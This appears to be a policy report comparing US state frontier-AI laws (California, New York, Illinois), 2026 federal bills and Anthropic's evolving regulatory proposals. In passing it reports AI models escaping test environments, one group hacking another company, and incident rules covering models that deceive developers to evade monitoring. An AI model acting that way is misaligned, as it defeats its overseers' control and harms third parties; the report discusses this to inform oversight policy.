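Three states have enacted most of what Anthropic asked for in July 2025, and Congress has enacted none of it. California acted less than three months after Anthropic published its two-page framework, and New York and Illinois then adopted much of California's wording. All three laws go further than Anthropic asked. Members of Congress have since written several bills on frontier AI, and the latest focus more on testing models and blocking dangerous ones than on disclosure.

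### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same "core regulatory template".

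The table compares Anthropic's framework with the duties that three enacted texts place on large developers: AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | Anthropic, July 2025 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
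| In force | Proposal only | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety policy and audits a year later |
| Published safety policy | Yes, on weapons and misaligned autonomy | Yes, on ten listed subjects | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten |
| Disclosure at release | Summary of tests, results and safeguards | Summary of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form |
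| Banned statements | Intentionally false or materially misleading ones about compliance | Materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless reasonable and in good faith | As in California | As in California |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 | Within 72 hours, or 24 |
| Outside review | None | Policy must describe the company's approach to it | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
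| Maximum penalty | Not stated; 30 days to correct a violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

Several of the ten subjects fill gaps in Anthropic's version. A company must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could be dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it responds to safety incidents, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also describe its approach to using outside evaluators, although California and New York apparently don't require it to use any.

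The state laws would also make it harder for a company like the hypothetical Tarn to weaken its policy quietly. If Tarn materially changed its policy, all three states would require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But no official has to accept the justification, and the change might be in effect for several weeks before the public learned of it.

Anthropic left "deploy" undefined. The states define it as making a model available to a third party for use, so a company can't delay its report just by calling a public release a "preview", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The definition exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which leaves some room for argument about small test releases.

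The incident reports and the regular summaries of risks from internal use go to state officials, not the public. All three states exempt them from public-records requests. California's legislators said that publishing the details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials will publish anonymised information about incidents every year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. This is a reasonable way to protect sensitive details, but customers comparing developers won't learn from the annual reports which of them had lost control of a model.

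New York kept the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticised in 2025. But the final law uses California's narrow list of reportable incidents, which addresses his complaint that the original definition was too broad.

New York also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write regulations under the law. The office can consider requiring more reports or publications, such as further information after an incident, if it thinks they would help safety and transparency. This partly addresses ARI's worry that a disclosure law would go out of date while legislators were busy with other things. Large developers have to file a statement with the office at least every two years, naming their main owners and contacts, and share the office's running costs.

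No large developer may develop or deploy a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. The office does not judge whether the model is safe, as a licensing body would. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar rule that requires yearly renewal.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to make developers pay for an independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on safety policies and disclosure, including the requirement to follow their own policies. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

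Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. Publication should help with this. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy, which has to explain the auditor's methods and any material departure from the rules.

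This kind of audit could catch an honest mistake, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but it would do much less about a weak policy. If Tarn gave its model the short biology quiz it had promised, the auditor would probably report that it had complied, because the Illinois law does not require the auditor to assess whether the quiz was a good test.

Like Anthropic's framework, the three laws set no minimum standard for the safeguards themselves and give officials no general power to stop a dangerous release. They differ from it by not giving companies 30 days to correct a violation and not letting them redact material merely because it is confidential business information. They also don't require a separate self-certification, but a company that falsely says it is following its policy still breaks the law.

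### How far Anthropic influenced the laws

Anthropic supported the state laws, as it noted in June 2026, but that does not mean it caused them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the recommendations of Newsom's working group. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's sources.

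The dates also leave Anthropic's influence on the law unclear. Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 six months before Anthropic published its framework, but legislators were still making major changes in July and September 2025. Anthropic had sent the working group its views in March, and Wiener's office later acknowledged the company's technical help. Anthropic, like many others, therefore had opportunities to influence the final bill.

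New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, before the framework existed. Governor Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text but kept several of New York's own provisions. Illinois modelled its law on both states' laws.

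Anthropic probably had more influence through its own example than through its proposal. Legislators in California and New York wrote into their laws that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some companies were not disclosing enough. Anthropic had started that practice with its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. There is better evidence that this policy helped shape the laws than that the July 2025 framework did.

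The states also acted because Congress was slow. In October 2024, Anthropic had described state laws as a backstop for that situation. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported.

### What companies publish because of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force the longest, and Anthropic's response to it illustrates what such a law changes. In December 2025 the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to Anthropic, the framework sets out tiers for judging how dangerous a model's abilities are in these areas, and describes the safeguards, how the company protects model weights, and how it responds to safety incidents.

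Much of this was familiar. Anthropic said the document largely grew out of practices it had followed for years. The treatment of cyberattacks was probably the most important addition.

SB 53 lets a company put the required summaries in its system card, so releasing a model does not require a new kind of document. For Anthropic, the law mostly made existing practice mandatory. It should make more difference at companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, which had disclosed less about their risk tests.

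The larger change for Anthropic is that California can now fine it for breaking the compliance framework, though not simply for breaking the RSP, which Anthropic kept as a separate, voluntary policy. Anthropic explained that the RSP describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

This distinction is reasonable, but a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to limit the legally enforced document to promises it can easily keep, and to put the ambitious ones somewhere else. When Anthropic's RSP dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, SB 53 would have required a justification only if Anthropic had also materially changed its compliance framework.

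SB 53 still applies to what Anthropic says about its voluntary policy, because the law bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. Anthropic could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to follow the RSP, but not by openly abandoning part of it.

### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, joined by four other House members from both parties, released their 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It contained much of Anthropic's July 2025 framework and most of what the states had added. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would require large developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to a federal official. The draft would also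 require a form of third-party audit and ban retaliation against whistleblowers.

The draft's penalties, up to $1 million a day according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), were much higher than the states'. The draft also defined a critical safety incident differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an incident would not have to cause harm, so a company would presumably have had to report stolen weights before anyone was hurt. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. Safety groups objected mainly to the draft's plan to override state laws.

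In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). According to a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would require transparency and incident reports from every frontier developer, and would also require large ones to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The post called it "still a visibility bill at heart", but it also included an emergency power for the government.

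That week an advanced AI system had escaped from its developer's testing environment. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape in arguing for the bill, saying that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). This is close to Anthropic's original argument for transparency. But none of the eleven AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

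By then many advocates wanted more than disclosure. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders about the summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. They argued that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards and asked for mandatory independent audits.

Senators were already discussing something similar. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes talks between John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Their bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models. The senators had not published the bill's text. Joining the talks was a notable change for Cruz, who had led the Senate's attempt to freeze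 state AI laws a year earlier.

Three more proposals had appeared by 4 December, when Hashim and colleagues compared them. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

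| Proposal | How outsiders would learn about models | What it adds to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports, third-party audit | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Much the same, with a yearly audit for large developers | Registration and an emergency power |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Checks by independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
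| MONITOR Act | Checks by independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators working inside companies | Binding safety standards, power to block models, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, limits on how fast capabilities grow |

In Hashim and colleagues' comparison, the December proposals differ mainly in who tests the models and how much power the government has over them. The comparison does not mention published safety policies. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a company used them, even internally. The draft's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

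None of these proposals was law as of early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control. The White House has moved faster on outside review. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies that meet the deadline will have auditors before any federal law requires them to publish a safety policy.

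## Why did Anthropic say in 2026 that transparency was not enough?

Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models before most of the bills that now include that power were introduced in Congress. On 10 June 2026 it published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which keeps most of the disclosure rules from July 2025 and adds outside evaluators, security duties and several ways to stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons the same day in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

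### Amodei's case for binding rules

Amodei thought disclosure had suited the years when nobody could say exactly what the risks would be. He said that regulators of a new technology often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs, a point he associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Disclosure was meant to show when the risks had become definite enough for detailed rules.

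For Amodei, that point came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April because of its hacking abilities. He wrote that it proved AI models were "now tools of global and national strategic consequence". He welcomed an executive order by President Trump that gave the government a somewhat larger role in AI, but he wanted the government to do much more.

Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill many people if they are badly designed. His main example was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. He proposed that frontier models likewise go through technical tests and audits, and that the government block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. He had asked for something close to this in his Senate testimony (Amodei,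 2023), so he was partly returning to an idea he had set aside as premature.

The essay makes a good case for binding rules on cyberattacks but a weaker one for rules on the other risks, because Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". By his own test for moving past disclosure, only the cyber risk had clearly become definite. A footnote partly answers this objection. Biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, and the catastrophe could be much worse, so waiting for equally clear evidence could be very dangerous. That argument is reasonable, but it would have supported binding rules on biological weapons in 2025 as well.

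Amodei also thought the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter controls. He did not specify those controls because he thought it was too early to design them.

### Where the evidence came from

In March 2025 Anthropic told California's working group that transparency could be a "low-cost, high-impact means of growing the evidence base". The evidence base grew, but most of the new evidence did not come from the kind of law Anthropic was proposing.

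The most important evidence came from tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview and chose to publish. Anthropic's July 2025 framework would not have required publication, because it did not list cyberattacks as a risk. California's SB 53 was already in force and may have required a summary of Anthropic's risk assessments, since outside partners were using the model. But SB 53 did not require the long account of working attacks that made the announcement striking.

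The UK's AISI provided independent evidence by running its own tests on the model. The software flaws were also unusually easy to verify, because a program's maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real. Readers of a system card largely have to trust the biology scores it reports.

The 2025 plan was therefore right that publication would help lawmakers, but the publication was voluntary and came from a company that already wanted regulation. A competitor with a similar model could have said nothing. That is as much a reason to require disclosure as to adopt rules that go beyond it.

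Lawfare quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei wrote that the search for evidence must be honest enough to "also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". The June essay is less balanced. For example, it does not mention that AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

### What developers would have to do

The framework would apply to very large developers and cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic said it was more confident about some parts than others. In July, it recorded that publishing the framework had fulfilled one of its goals under its Responsible Scaling Policy, to produce a "roadmap for policymakers".

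**Safety frameworks and risk reports.** Each developer would publish and follow a safety framework, much like the SDF in the 2025 proposal. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. The report would describe what the models can do, how people could use them to cause harm or how they could cause harm on their own, and how much risk remains after safeguards.

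Anthropic said a reader of these reports should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and judge the level of risk much as someone who had seen everything would. Its own report two months later arguably fell short on automated research, where the public version made a close judgement look settled.

In July 2025 Anthropic wanted a system card for every new model. Its detailed 2026 provision would require one only when a company releases a model "for general access" that is materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the four risk areas, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. This would save work on minor releases. But the provision would not have required a card for Mythos Preview, the model Amodei used to justify the new rules, because it went only to selected partners. The public might have had to wait up to six months for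 the next risk report.

Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a government agency, the same deadline as in California. The theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt. An incident in which a model deceived its developer to escape control would also count if the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

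Anthropic's definition might exclude other serious events. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI models had broken out of a controlled research environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Under Anthropic's definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report this only if the models had deceived the company or the damage had been catastrophic. In his essay, Amodei asks more simply for prompt reports of safety incidents in all four areas, which seems better.

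Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports and system cards, have access to the most capable models, and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review saying whether the developer's reasoning was sound and its redactions appropriate, and whether the evaluator agreed with the developer about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely, including for its conduct during the review.

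This goes further than the Illinois audit, which checks only compliance. If the hypothetical company Tarn relied on its short biology quiz, an evaluator could say the quiz was a poor test.

Anthropic acknowledged that too few qualified evaluators exist and that companies might look for the most lenient one. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, or that the AI industry could pay them from a common fund. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, makes a good case for starting with government evaluations. Because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private evaluation industry built from scratch. But an understaffed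 agency might not keep pace with new releases.

Developers would have to protect their model weights, training systems and internal processes against hackers and their own staff. They would describe their security publicly in general terms, give the agency details on request, and regularly hire or assign people to try to break in. They could also report "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. Anthropic said that security should match the harm a theft could cause, but it did not set a minimum level of protection.

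The agency could seek fines from companies that fail to run the required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. Anthropic gave no percentage, but even a low one could produce a large fine. Kahn put Anthropic's revenue in August at an annual rate of $65 billion, so a 1% fine would be $650 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

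Developers would also need anonymous internal channels for employees and contractors to report broken rules and serious risks to public safety. The law would ban retaliation against people who report in good faith to the agency or other appropriate authorities. This would probably protect the Tarn engineer worried about attacks on water plants.

The second half of the framework aims to protect society if these measures fail or a dangerous model comes from a company they do not cover. Anthropic wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and governments to stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. It also wanted the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, in under seven days.

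### How the government could block a model

Anthropic was less certain how to give the government a blocking power, so it offered options that lawmakers could combine. In its main example, an agency would review the company's documents and the evaluator's report. It could act if:

- the company had not completed or published the required documents or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or not independent
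- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models "as deployed", even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine or bar the company from releasing more covered models until it had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggested ways to prevent officials from misusing this power. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy. In an emergency it could issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. It could be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and companies would have a fast way to challenge its decisions.

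This power is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The framework does not clearly require a company to wait for an evaluator's verdict before it releases a model, so the agency might have to act after the public had access, which would be too late if the company had published the model's weights. Amodei's essay calls for mandatory testing by a third party, but under the framework the developer runs the required tests and the third party mainly reviews them. The limit on the agency's own judgement could also keep it from acting on a danger that government scientists found but the company and its evaluator had both missed.

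On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published the framework, a Commerce Department order showed why the company might want such limits. The order required a licence to give any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern.

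Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order would not have met several of the safeguards Anthropic had just proposed. The Commerce Department did not go to court first, and Anthropic believed the technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards could draw similar abilities out of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. The department later withdrew the restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

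Some people thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by stressing how dangerous its models were. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if you describe your product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

### The two proposals compared

The table sets what Anthropic proposed in July 2025 beside the version of June 2026.

| | July 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
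|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; misaligned autonomy | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, automated research | Two added; chemical, radiological and nuclear threats dropped |
| System cards | For new models and substantial new capabilities | For general releases that are materially more capable or less protected | Narrower for minor releases, but covers weakened safeguards |
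| Certification | On the company's website | Yearly, to an agency | Strengthened |
| False statements | Illegal if about compliance with the policy | Also illegal if about required evaluations and disclosures | Strengthened |
| Penalties | Civil penalties of unstated size, after 30 days to correct a violation | Scaled to global revenue; no cure period | Strengthened |
| Whistleblowers | Existing law, plus a process described in the policy | Anonymous channels and a ban on retaliation | Strengthened |
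| Risk reports | None | At least every six months | New |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days | New |
| Outside review | None | At least one independent evaluator | New |
| Security programme | None | Required | New |
| Power to block models | None | Several options | New |
| Old versions of the policy | Kept for five years | Not mentioned | Dropped |

The new version fills most of the gaps critics found in the old one. It still sets no minimum standard for a company's safeguards, but an evaluator could now say publicly that the safeguards were too weak, and the agency might be able to act on that. Dropping the rule about old versions looks like an oversight.

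### Complaints that it was too strict or self-serving

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposals as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

The next day David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, repeated his charge that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture. In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast, Amodei defended the company in a long post on X. According to Kahn, Amodei said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The exemptions for smaller companies support this claim.

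In the argument that followed, Sacks wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He expected long queues of models awaiting approval, while China would accept no such constraints. This worry applies to the FAA model in Amodei's essay, but much less to the framework, which doesn't clearly make companies wait for approval. Kahn took Amodei's side and pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But frontier AI companies, unlike restaurants, need billions of dollars' worth of computer chips, so the example is weak evidence about competition among them.

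Newcomer and Dotan (2026), in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, argued that Anthropic's long record of worrying about safety showed it was sincere, and that this sincerity had also been good for business because it helped the company recruit researchers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the company's policy advocacy as part of a strategy to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. The Next Web noted that Anthropic published the proposals while it was preparing to go public and fighting the Pentagon in court.

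The New Republic attacked the company from the left, comparing Amodei's plan to the climate pledges of oil companies. Many of those companies had backed a global carbon tax that governments had no practical way to introduce. The comparison is partly fair, since a company risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. But the magazine also wanted stringent regulation of AI companies, and its doubts about Amodei's motives are not a reason to reject evaluators or larger fines.

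### Complaints that it was too late or too weak

Amodei worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. Others thought Anthropic was also asking for too little. On 4 June, Anthropic had published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. The company wrote there that slowing AI development, if possible, would "likely be a good thing". In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) agreed with the warning but thought the company had understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it. Goldstein also noted that the report never mentioned China.

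The framework that followed six days later did not limit the pace of development. Companies would have to test for automated research and report on it, but they could continue development unless someone found a significant risk of catastrophe. There is a large gap between what Anthropic feared and what it asked Congress to do.

In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thought Anthropic's approach could work if AI safety mainly needed care and operational excellence, but he thought the outlook was grim if the problems went well beyond that.

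By November, Amodei also wanted more than transparency. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic had already begun working with some voluntarily. Amodei still opposed a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he was now convinced that developers had to slow down.

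Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans in Congress had done little to regulate AI development. Stanton thought this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though the White House might still resist.

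## When should a federal law override state laws?

By December 2026, Anthropic wanted Congress to set minimum rules for frontier AI and leave states mostly free to demand more. But a draft bill it had circulated in Congress that autumn would have overridden the three main state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

### From a possibility to a condition

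In its October 2024 post, Anthropic preferred federal law and treated state laws as a backstop. It wrote only that federal regulation "could also serve to pre-empt state regulation", and set no condition on how strict the federal law had to be. In his June 2025 op-ed, Amodei objected to freezing state laws with nothing to replace them, but was willing to let a national disclosure rule override state ones.

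The June 2026 framework is much more demanding. In it, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a system that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Even then, it should do so only for specific functions that it has expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators, or closely related reporting. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in the federal text in the states' favour.

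Anthropic also wanted to preserve lawsuits under state law, such as negligence claims. Obeying the federal rules would not by itself protect a company from these lawsuits. For example, if a company's model injured someone, the company could not end the case just by showing that it had filed all its federal reports.

The condition is hard to apply to the power to block models, because the framework offers several options for that power without choosing between them. The sponsor of a weak bill could pick the mildest option and claim to have followed Anthropic's advice. The word "strongest" suggests that the mildest option would not be enough, but Anthropic never listed the measures it meant.

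### The draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, the draft would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Illinois has a similar rule. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

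To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic took the draft's harm thresholds from California law, where they mainly determine which dangers a company has to plan for. In the draft, they would determine when the government could act. A company can plan for a disaster that may never happen, but by the time officials can prove that a disaster on that scale is imminent, they may have very little time left to prevent it.

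The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, this meant overriding SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

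| | June 2026 framework | October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for overriding state law | A federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | None beyond passing the draft |
| State rules affected | Functions Congress expressly takes over, such as risk testing, evaluator licensing and related reporting | Disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting, and suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
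| State lawsuits | Preserved | Common-law liability preserved, according to Anthropic |
| Evaluators | Published standards, with licensing and ratings as options | Registration, with no standards or licences |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing documents, a poor evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent risk above the harm thresholds |
| Who could block it | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

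The June framework and the October draft would affect fairly similar sets of state rules, but they differ mainly in what Congress would supply in return. Suppose Tarn gave its evaluator two days and no access to its best model. Under the June framework's main example, an agency could seek to stop Tarn's next release until Tarn had arranged a proper evaluation. Under the October draft, the Commerce Department would apparently have had to convince a judge that disaster was imminent, with little help from an evaluator who had seen almost nothing. The draft therefore failed Anthropic's June test for overriding state law.

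### What the critics objected to

Hashim's main complaint was that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. As it stood in October, that bill would have overridden much the same state laws, but it set standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

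Anthropic had warned of this problem in June, calling it "evaluator shopping". Banning payments that depend on the result would not solve it, because an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Illinois's law has the same weakness, but it at least requires an auditor to have access to experts in frontier model safety. The draft would have overridden that requirement without adding a similar one.

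Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it required a court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The court would also decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. A judge would still have had to assess the danger to decide whether it was imminent, so the omission may matter less than Calvin feared. But a law meant to prevent catastrophes should mention both kinds of harm.

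Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a dangerous model. This is hard to judge. None of the three state laws gives officials a general power to stop a release, so the draft would have created a clear federal power where little existed. But it would also have prevented states from creating a stronger one and state courts from stepping in. It would mostly have limited what states could do later, which is a serious loss if Congress takes years to return to the subject.

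The draft would have been hard to update, too. Hashim points out that it does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, told Hashim that a law which overrides many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

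Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. He said it had good provisions on security at AI companies and addressed models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. But he still thought that passing it could prevent stronger regulation when stronger state laws were imminent.

Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. The company had reason to be afraid, because in June the Commerce Department had used export controls, without going to court, to force it to withdraw two models. That experience supports the draft's requirement for a court order, but it is a poor reason to override state law, since no state had done anything similar. According to Anthropic, the draft did not even restrict those export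 controls.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of his statement. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see what it would look like as a bill. Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and it did not include everything the company eventually wanted in law.

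Cimino wrote that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". The October 2024 post does not include this condition, but the June 2026 framework does, which makes the draft harder to explain. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong federal standard, and the comparison with the framework supports his view.

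Cimino cited the federal rules for nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices to show that preemption is a normal part of American law. These examples don't help Anthropic's draft much, because states give up their own safety rules in those fields in return for federal review in advance. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence before it can operate, and a new high-risk device generally needs federal approval before its maker can sell it. Under Anthropic's draft, states would give up their rules in return for registered evaluators and a power to go to court.

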